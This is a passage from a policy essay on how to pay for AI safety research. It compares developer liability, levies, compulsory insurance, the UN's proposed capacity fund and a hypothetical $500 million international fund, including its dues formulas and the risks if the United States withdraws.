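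But making developers pay would still leave gaps. A company liable for its own accidents will pay for precautions in its own products, but it still gains little from a discovery that its rivals can copy. It also cannot pay more in damages than it owns. And there may be nobody to bill if the harm comes from a downloaded model that a stranger modified, or from a company that has since closed.

### What poorer countries object to

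Mottley also complained, allAfrica reports, that small states seldom get a say in rules that apply to them. That complaint applies whether governments or companies pay. At the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July 2026, 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI. CADE, a civil-society project, reports in *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* that one theme of the co-chairs' summary was that developing countries need the capacity to shape and govern AI as well as access to it.

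A finance minister in one of these countries could reasonably refuse to pay for research on models foreign companies built, under standards those companies' governments wrote. She has other uses for the money, such as internet access. A third of humanity is still offline, as UN Secretary-General António Guterres pointed out in Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026). Advocates of the public-good framing can rightly reply that her citizens would be safer too, but it doesn't follow that they should pay as much as Americans. Samuelson's condition determines how much of a public good governments should supply, but not how they should split the cost.

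Charging developers would not fully protect her either, because companies would pass some of the cost on to customers in her country. A vote on how the fund spends its money would protect her better. CERN, the European physics laboratory, gives each member state one vote regardless of what it pays. But large contributors may leave if smaller ones keep outvoting them.

### Dividing the bill

The two positions are compatible if developers pay for the risk of their own products and the public pays for knowledge that nobody can sell. In Mottley's example, the developer should cover the bank's losses and the cost of testing and fixing its agent. These are costs of selling that agent, just as brakes are a cost of selling a car. An account of how the agent got in would help banks everywhere, and nobody could sell it once it was public. Developers should have to report such incidents, and the public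 should pay for people to check the reports and publish the lessons.

The same division works for testing. A developer should pay for tests of its new model, preferably through a pooled fund that chooses the evaluator. Governments should pay for new testing methods that any evaluator can use. Governments and developers can split the cost of a project like the interpretability method because it would help both the developer and the public.

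### What an international AI body might cost

Curl reviewed the budgets of 20 international organisations to estimate what a new one for AI would cost. The budgets ranged from $10 million a year for the UN's climate science panel to $3 billion for the International Space Station. He also considered which problems more money would not solve.

| Function | Estimated cost per year | What money would not solve |
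|---|---|---|
| Building scientific consensus | $5–50 million | Forecasts of AI progress are highly subjective |
| Coordinating policy | $50–500 million | Countries resist giving up authority |
| Enforcing standards | $50–500 million | The few countries that control AI chips can set rules without an international body |
| Managing systemic risks and crises | $100 million–1 billion | Many harms need specialists from existing bodies, such as the WHO |
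| Joint research | $1–10 billion | Companies can outbid even groups of countries for staff and computing |
| Sharing AI's benefits | $1–10 billion | Companies are reluctant to share their models |

The top of each range is ten times the bottom because no existing organisation does quite the same job. The estimates also date from October 2024, and an AI body hiring today would compete with much richer companies. But Curl thought research on AI risks alone would cost less than a full joint research programme, since researchers can often test and adjust existing models instead of training their own.

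He proposed five principles for financing such a body:

1. Members' dues should reflect what they gain from it.
2. Members in difficulty should be able to delay payment, but the body should be able to penalise those that simply don't pay.
3. It should be able to do its core work without any voluntary contributions.
4. It should have formal rules for gifts that donors tie to a purpose.
5. It should earn some of its own income.

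The first principle is hard to apply to AI safety. The International Maritime Organization charges each member according to the size of its merchant fleet, and countries with many ships gain most from safe shipping. The country with the most advanced AI would also gain a lot from a safety body, but it may feel it is paying for its own inspection.

### Dues, gifts, fees and levies

Assessed contributions are the steadiest source of money as long as members pay. During the Greek debt crisis in 2011, CERN temporarily suspended Greece's fees so that the country could keep its own research institutes open. The UN took away Lebanon's vote in 2023 for not paying. An AI body could also suspend the votes of members in arrears, or refuse them new grants. Curl also lists suspending access to model evaluations and emergency assistance, but that would be a mistake for a safety body, because a country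 that misses a warning about a dangerous model may endanger its neighbours.

Voluntary money can arrive sooner. In *Philanthropy’s Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution*, Harris and Deb (2024) proposed that foundations pay for a temporary international body without waiting for governments to agree on a permanent one. It would try out ways of governing AI and publish what it learned. Deb worked for a philanthropic organisation, which may have inclined him to favour a role for philanthropy. The proposal is still a good way to start a fund, but foundations answer to no electorate. Pledges of shares from AI companies would make a safety body's income depend on the companies it examines.

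Fees on audits would raise much less. Curl estimated roughly $10 million a year, based on about 45 companies able to build their own leading models and a fee of about $200,000 per audit. A body could charge more, since listed American companies spend an average of $2.2 million to comply with one financial reporting law. It should be more careful about selling its standards, which is what the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) does. Royalties supplied nearly a third of ISO's revenue in 2023, but a safety standard that people have to buy is a club good rather than a public good.

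A levy could raise far more. If companies sold $250 billion of AI services a year, a 0.2% levy would raise $500 million. Governments could tax computing power instead, which would put more of the burden on companies that train large models. But this tax would make safety experiments more expensive unless governments exempted them, and it would encourage companies to build data centres in countries without it.

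A flat levy also gives companies no reason to be careful. The US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, for example, gets most of its income from a fixed tax per barrel, so careful and careless companies pay the same rate. Trout expects such national compensation funds to do nothing for safety unless strict regulation accompanies them. A flat levy for research would have the same weakness, which governments could reduce by charging a higher rate to developers with poor inspection results, as an American nuclear insurer does with its premiums.

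### Insurance that makes developers fund research

Compulsory insurance could both raise money for research and reward care. Trout favours a version that would apply only to the few leading developers. Each would need at least about $2 billion of cover against specified catastrophes, such as the failure of critical infrastructure. Developers could not buy it from their own subsidiaries, because a subsidiary would be unlikely to demand precautions from its parent. A broader requirement that covered many small accidents would do less good, since insurers would spread their attention over thousands of customers and could exclude the worst disasters.

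Ordinary insurers probably would not sell such large policies. After talking to some of them, Trout thought a few might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover, at a yearly price of 6–10% of the maximum payout. At 10%, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year. He therefore wants governments to encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. If the developers refused, governments would make insurance companies provide the cover jointly, at a higher price.

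A mutual would have good reason to fund safety research, because its owners would save money on every accident the research prevented. No leading developer could leave the cost to the others, since all of them would have to be insured. The American nuclear industry has a similar arrangement. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the operators realised that one badly run plant could ruin the whole industry's reputation. They set up an institute to inspect plants and a mutual to insure them. The mutual insures only members of the institute and uses the inspections to set premiums.

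The nuclear example also shows that insurance may not be enough. Operators already had liability insurance from another company before Three Mile Island, and the institute's success since then has depended partly on a federal regulator that can revoke licences. A $2 billion policy gives an insurer little reason to worry about damage above that amount, and no policy would pay out after human extinction. A mutual might also share its research only with its owners. Developers could pay for much applied safety work this way, but governments would still need to fund basic research and publish the results.

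### The UN's proposed fund

Guterres has proposed an international AI fund, but its purpose is to spread skills, data and affordable computing power to developing countries, not to reduce AI's risks. He set a target of $3 billion in February 2026, according to UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026). The plan comes from the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), which suggested starting with $1–3 billion. The money would help countries with very little AI capacity reach a basic level within two to four years. In 2024, 59% of UN members had no national AI strategy, including 84% of the least developed countries.

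A computing centre in a poor country would do almost nothing to stop a developer elsewhere from losing control of its most powerful model. The fund's work overlaps somewhat with safety, because people who test models in their own languages find failures that others miss. But a donor should judge the fund mainly as development aid.

All the ways of raising money for it are voluntary:

- Large technology companies could donate 0.01–0.05% of the value of certain transactions. Even at the higher rate, raising $3 billion would take $6 trillion of transactions.
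- Donors could make binding pledges for many years ahead, and the fund could sell bonds against them to get the money sooner. Similar bonds nearly doubled Gavi's funding in their first five years.
- Creditors could cancel a country's debts if it spent an equivalent amount on AI capacity.

The United Nations compares the company donations to a charge on airline tickets that has raised over $2.5 billion for global health since 2006. But France and other governments made that charge compulsory, whereas a technology company could decline to donate. Bonds might work better for safety research than for this fund, since early findings help make every later model safer. Bonds make money available sooner but don't increase the total, and donors have to pay the interest.

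In July 2026 Guterres said he would soon present recommendations for the fund. In late November, allAfrica still described it as a proposal and reported no pledges. The Bridgetown summit ended with a call for more investment in poorer countries' AI capacity, and participants proposed shared regional pools of AI chips (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to raise the money. The UN already has a Digital Cooperation Fund (2026), which planned to support its scientific panel on AI and the Global Dialogue in 2026.

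### A fund of $500 million a year

Suppose a group of governments sets up a separate fund for basic safety research, shared tests and incident reporting. Its budget of $500 million a year is a little over a quarter of what donors will probably give AI safety in 2026. They could divide it like this:

| Item | Millions of dollars | What it would buy |
|---|---|---|
| Basic research | 260 | Four institutes with 65 researchers each, at $1 million per researcher including computing |
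| Shared tests | 105 | Three well-secured evaluators at $35 million each |
| Local tests | 25 | 25 grants to adapt tests to other languages and countries |
| Incident reporting | 40 | A central office for $10 million and 30 national offices at $1 million each |
| Reserve | 45 | Six months of spending, saved up over about five years |
| Administration | 25 | Staff, accounts and outside reviews |

These costs are assumptions, and the cost per researcher is the least certain. If it were $2 million, the institutes could employ only 130 people. Incident reporting is cheap, but it needs laws that require companies to report.

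The governments also have to decide how much each of them owes. If the budget is *B* and member *i* has an amount *x* of whatever the formula measures, then

$$\text{dues}_i = B \times \frac{x_i}{x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_n}$$

A fund could base its dues on national income, which reflects ability to pay, or on frontier computing power, which is closer to the source of the risk. The shares below are round numbers assumed for illustration, and the dues are in millions of dollars.

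| Member | Share of income | Dues | Share of frontier computing | Dues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 25% | 125 | 70% | 350 |
| European Union | 20% | 100 | 5% | 25 |
| China | 15% | 75 | 15% | 75 |
| Japan | 5% | 25 | 2% | 10 |
| United Kingdom | 5% | 25 | 2% | 10 |
| India | 5% | 25 | 1% | 5 |
| All others | 25% | 125 | 5% | 25 |

The computing formula applies the developer-pays principle to countries, and most members would prefer it. India, for example, would pay a fifth of what it would owe under the income formula. But members would have to agree on which country counts as the owner when an American company runs a data centre in Norway, and companies keep much of the necessary information secret. American taxpayers would pay the $350 million unless their government recovered it from developers.

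### If the largest payer leaves

The United States might never join a fund. In September 2026 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026)). The next day his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned the Security Council that international dialogue on AI must not "drift toward global governance" (NYU CIC's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026)). Paying for research is not governance, but the administration might see testing American models that way. The United States could still cooperate on narrower matters, since NYU CIC also mentions a limited deal with China on AI incidents.

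Without the American dues, the fund would have $375 million under the income formula. It could stop adding to its reserve, close one of the four research institutes and cut $15 million from the grants for local tests. Under the computing formula, it would have only $150 million. The three evaluators and the incident offices would use $145 million of that, leaving $5 million for administration and nothing for research.

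The other members could try to make up the difference. If the departing member paid a share *s* of the budget, everyone else's dues would have to rise by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1-s}$$

which is 1.33 under the income formula and 3.33 under the computing formula. China's dues would rise from $75 million to $100 million in the first case and to $250 million in the second. China would then be paying half of the budget, so the fund would still depend heavily on one country.

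Limiting every contributor to 25% of the budget from the start would prevent this, but it would defeat the purpose of the computing formula. If all members took part, the United States and China would each pay $125 million. The others would have to pay the remaining $250 million, although they have only 15% of the computing power. India's dues would rise from $5 million to about $17 million.

The income formula is therefore safer, even though it puts less of the cost on the countries where the risk arises. A levy on developers could partly correct this. Suppose members other than the United States buy $85 billion of AI services a year. A 0.2% levy on those sales would raise $170 million, enough to pay for all the tests and incident reporting, and American companies would contribute whether or not their government joined. The levy and the remaining members' dues would together provide $545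 million under the income formula, but only $320 million under the computing formula.

The levy would need political support, because the Trump administration has threatened tariffs over other countries' taxes on digital services. Some leaders are willing to attach conditions to market access. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, for example, told the Bridgetown summit in a message that companies should have to accept a set of AI security principles before selling in a market. Until members agree on a levy, they should plan the fund's essential work around $375 million and treat any American money as extra.

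### Signs that the fund is failing

Late payment can do as much damage as withdrawal. The fund spends about $38 million a month, not counting what it saves. If the other members pay in January and the United States delays its payment until the following year, the fund will run out of money in late October under the income formula and at the end of April under the computing formula. A government could use such a delay to pressure evaluators without saying so. The fund should publish who has paid and when, and a member that is more than six months late without an agreed payment plan should lose its vote.

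Earmarking can change what the fund does without any vote by its members. Curl recommends rules, proposed by the legal scholar Kristina Daugirdas, that require several donors for each project, limit any one donor's share of a programme, and define in advance which restrictions are acceptable. For example, the rules might let a donor reserve its gift for tests of cyber abilities, but not for tests of a rival country's models. The rules are too weak if donors' favourite projects have more money than they can use while the members' own priorities lack funding.

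Contributors may also capture the fund, so that it serves their interests over the public's. One sign would be the fund taking six months to publish reports on models from the largest contributors' countries, but one month to publish others. Another would be outside evaluators repeatedly finding dangers in those models that the fund's own evaluators missed. Companies that pay the levy should not get board seats in return, and members should not vote on whether to publish findings about their own companies.

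Public money may also replace what companies would have spent. Suppose developers spend $400 million a year on basic safety research and cut that by $130 million after the fund begins spending $260 million. Total research spending then rises by only $130 million, so the public pays two dollars for each extra dollar of research. Before the fund starts, governments should require developers to publish annual figures for their safety spending and the share of their research computing used for safety. A cut in spending might have another cause, such as falling sales, but the computing share would help to tell the two apart, because a company that was merely short of money would have less reason to cut safety faster than its other research. If a developer's safety share falls as the fund grows, governments should raise that developer's levy and move the fund's grants to research that companies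 would not have funded themselves.
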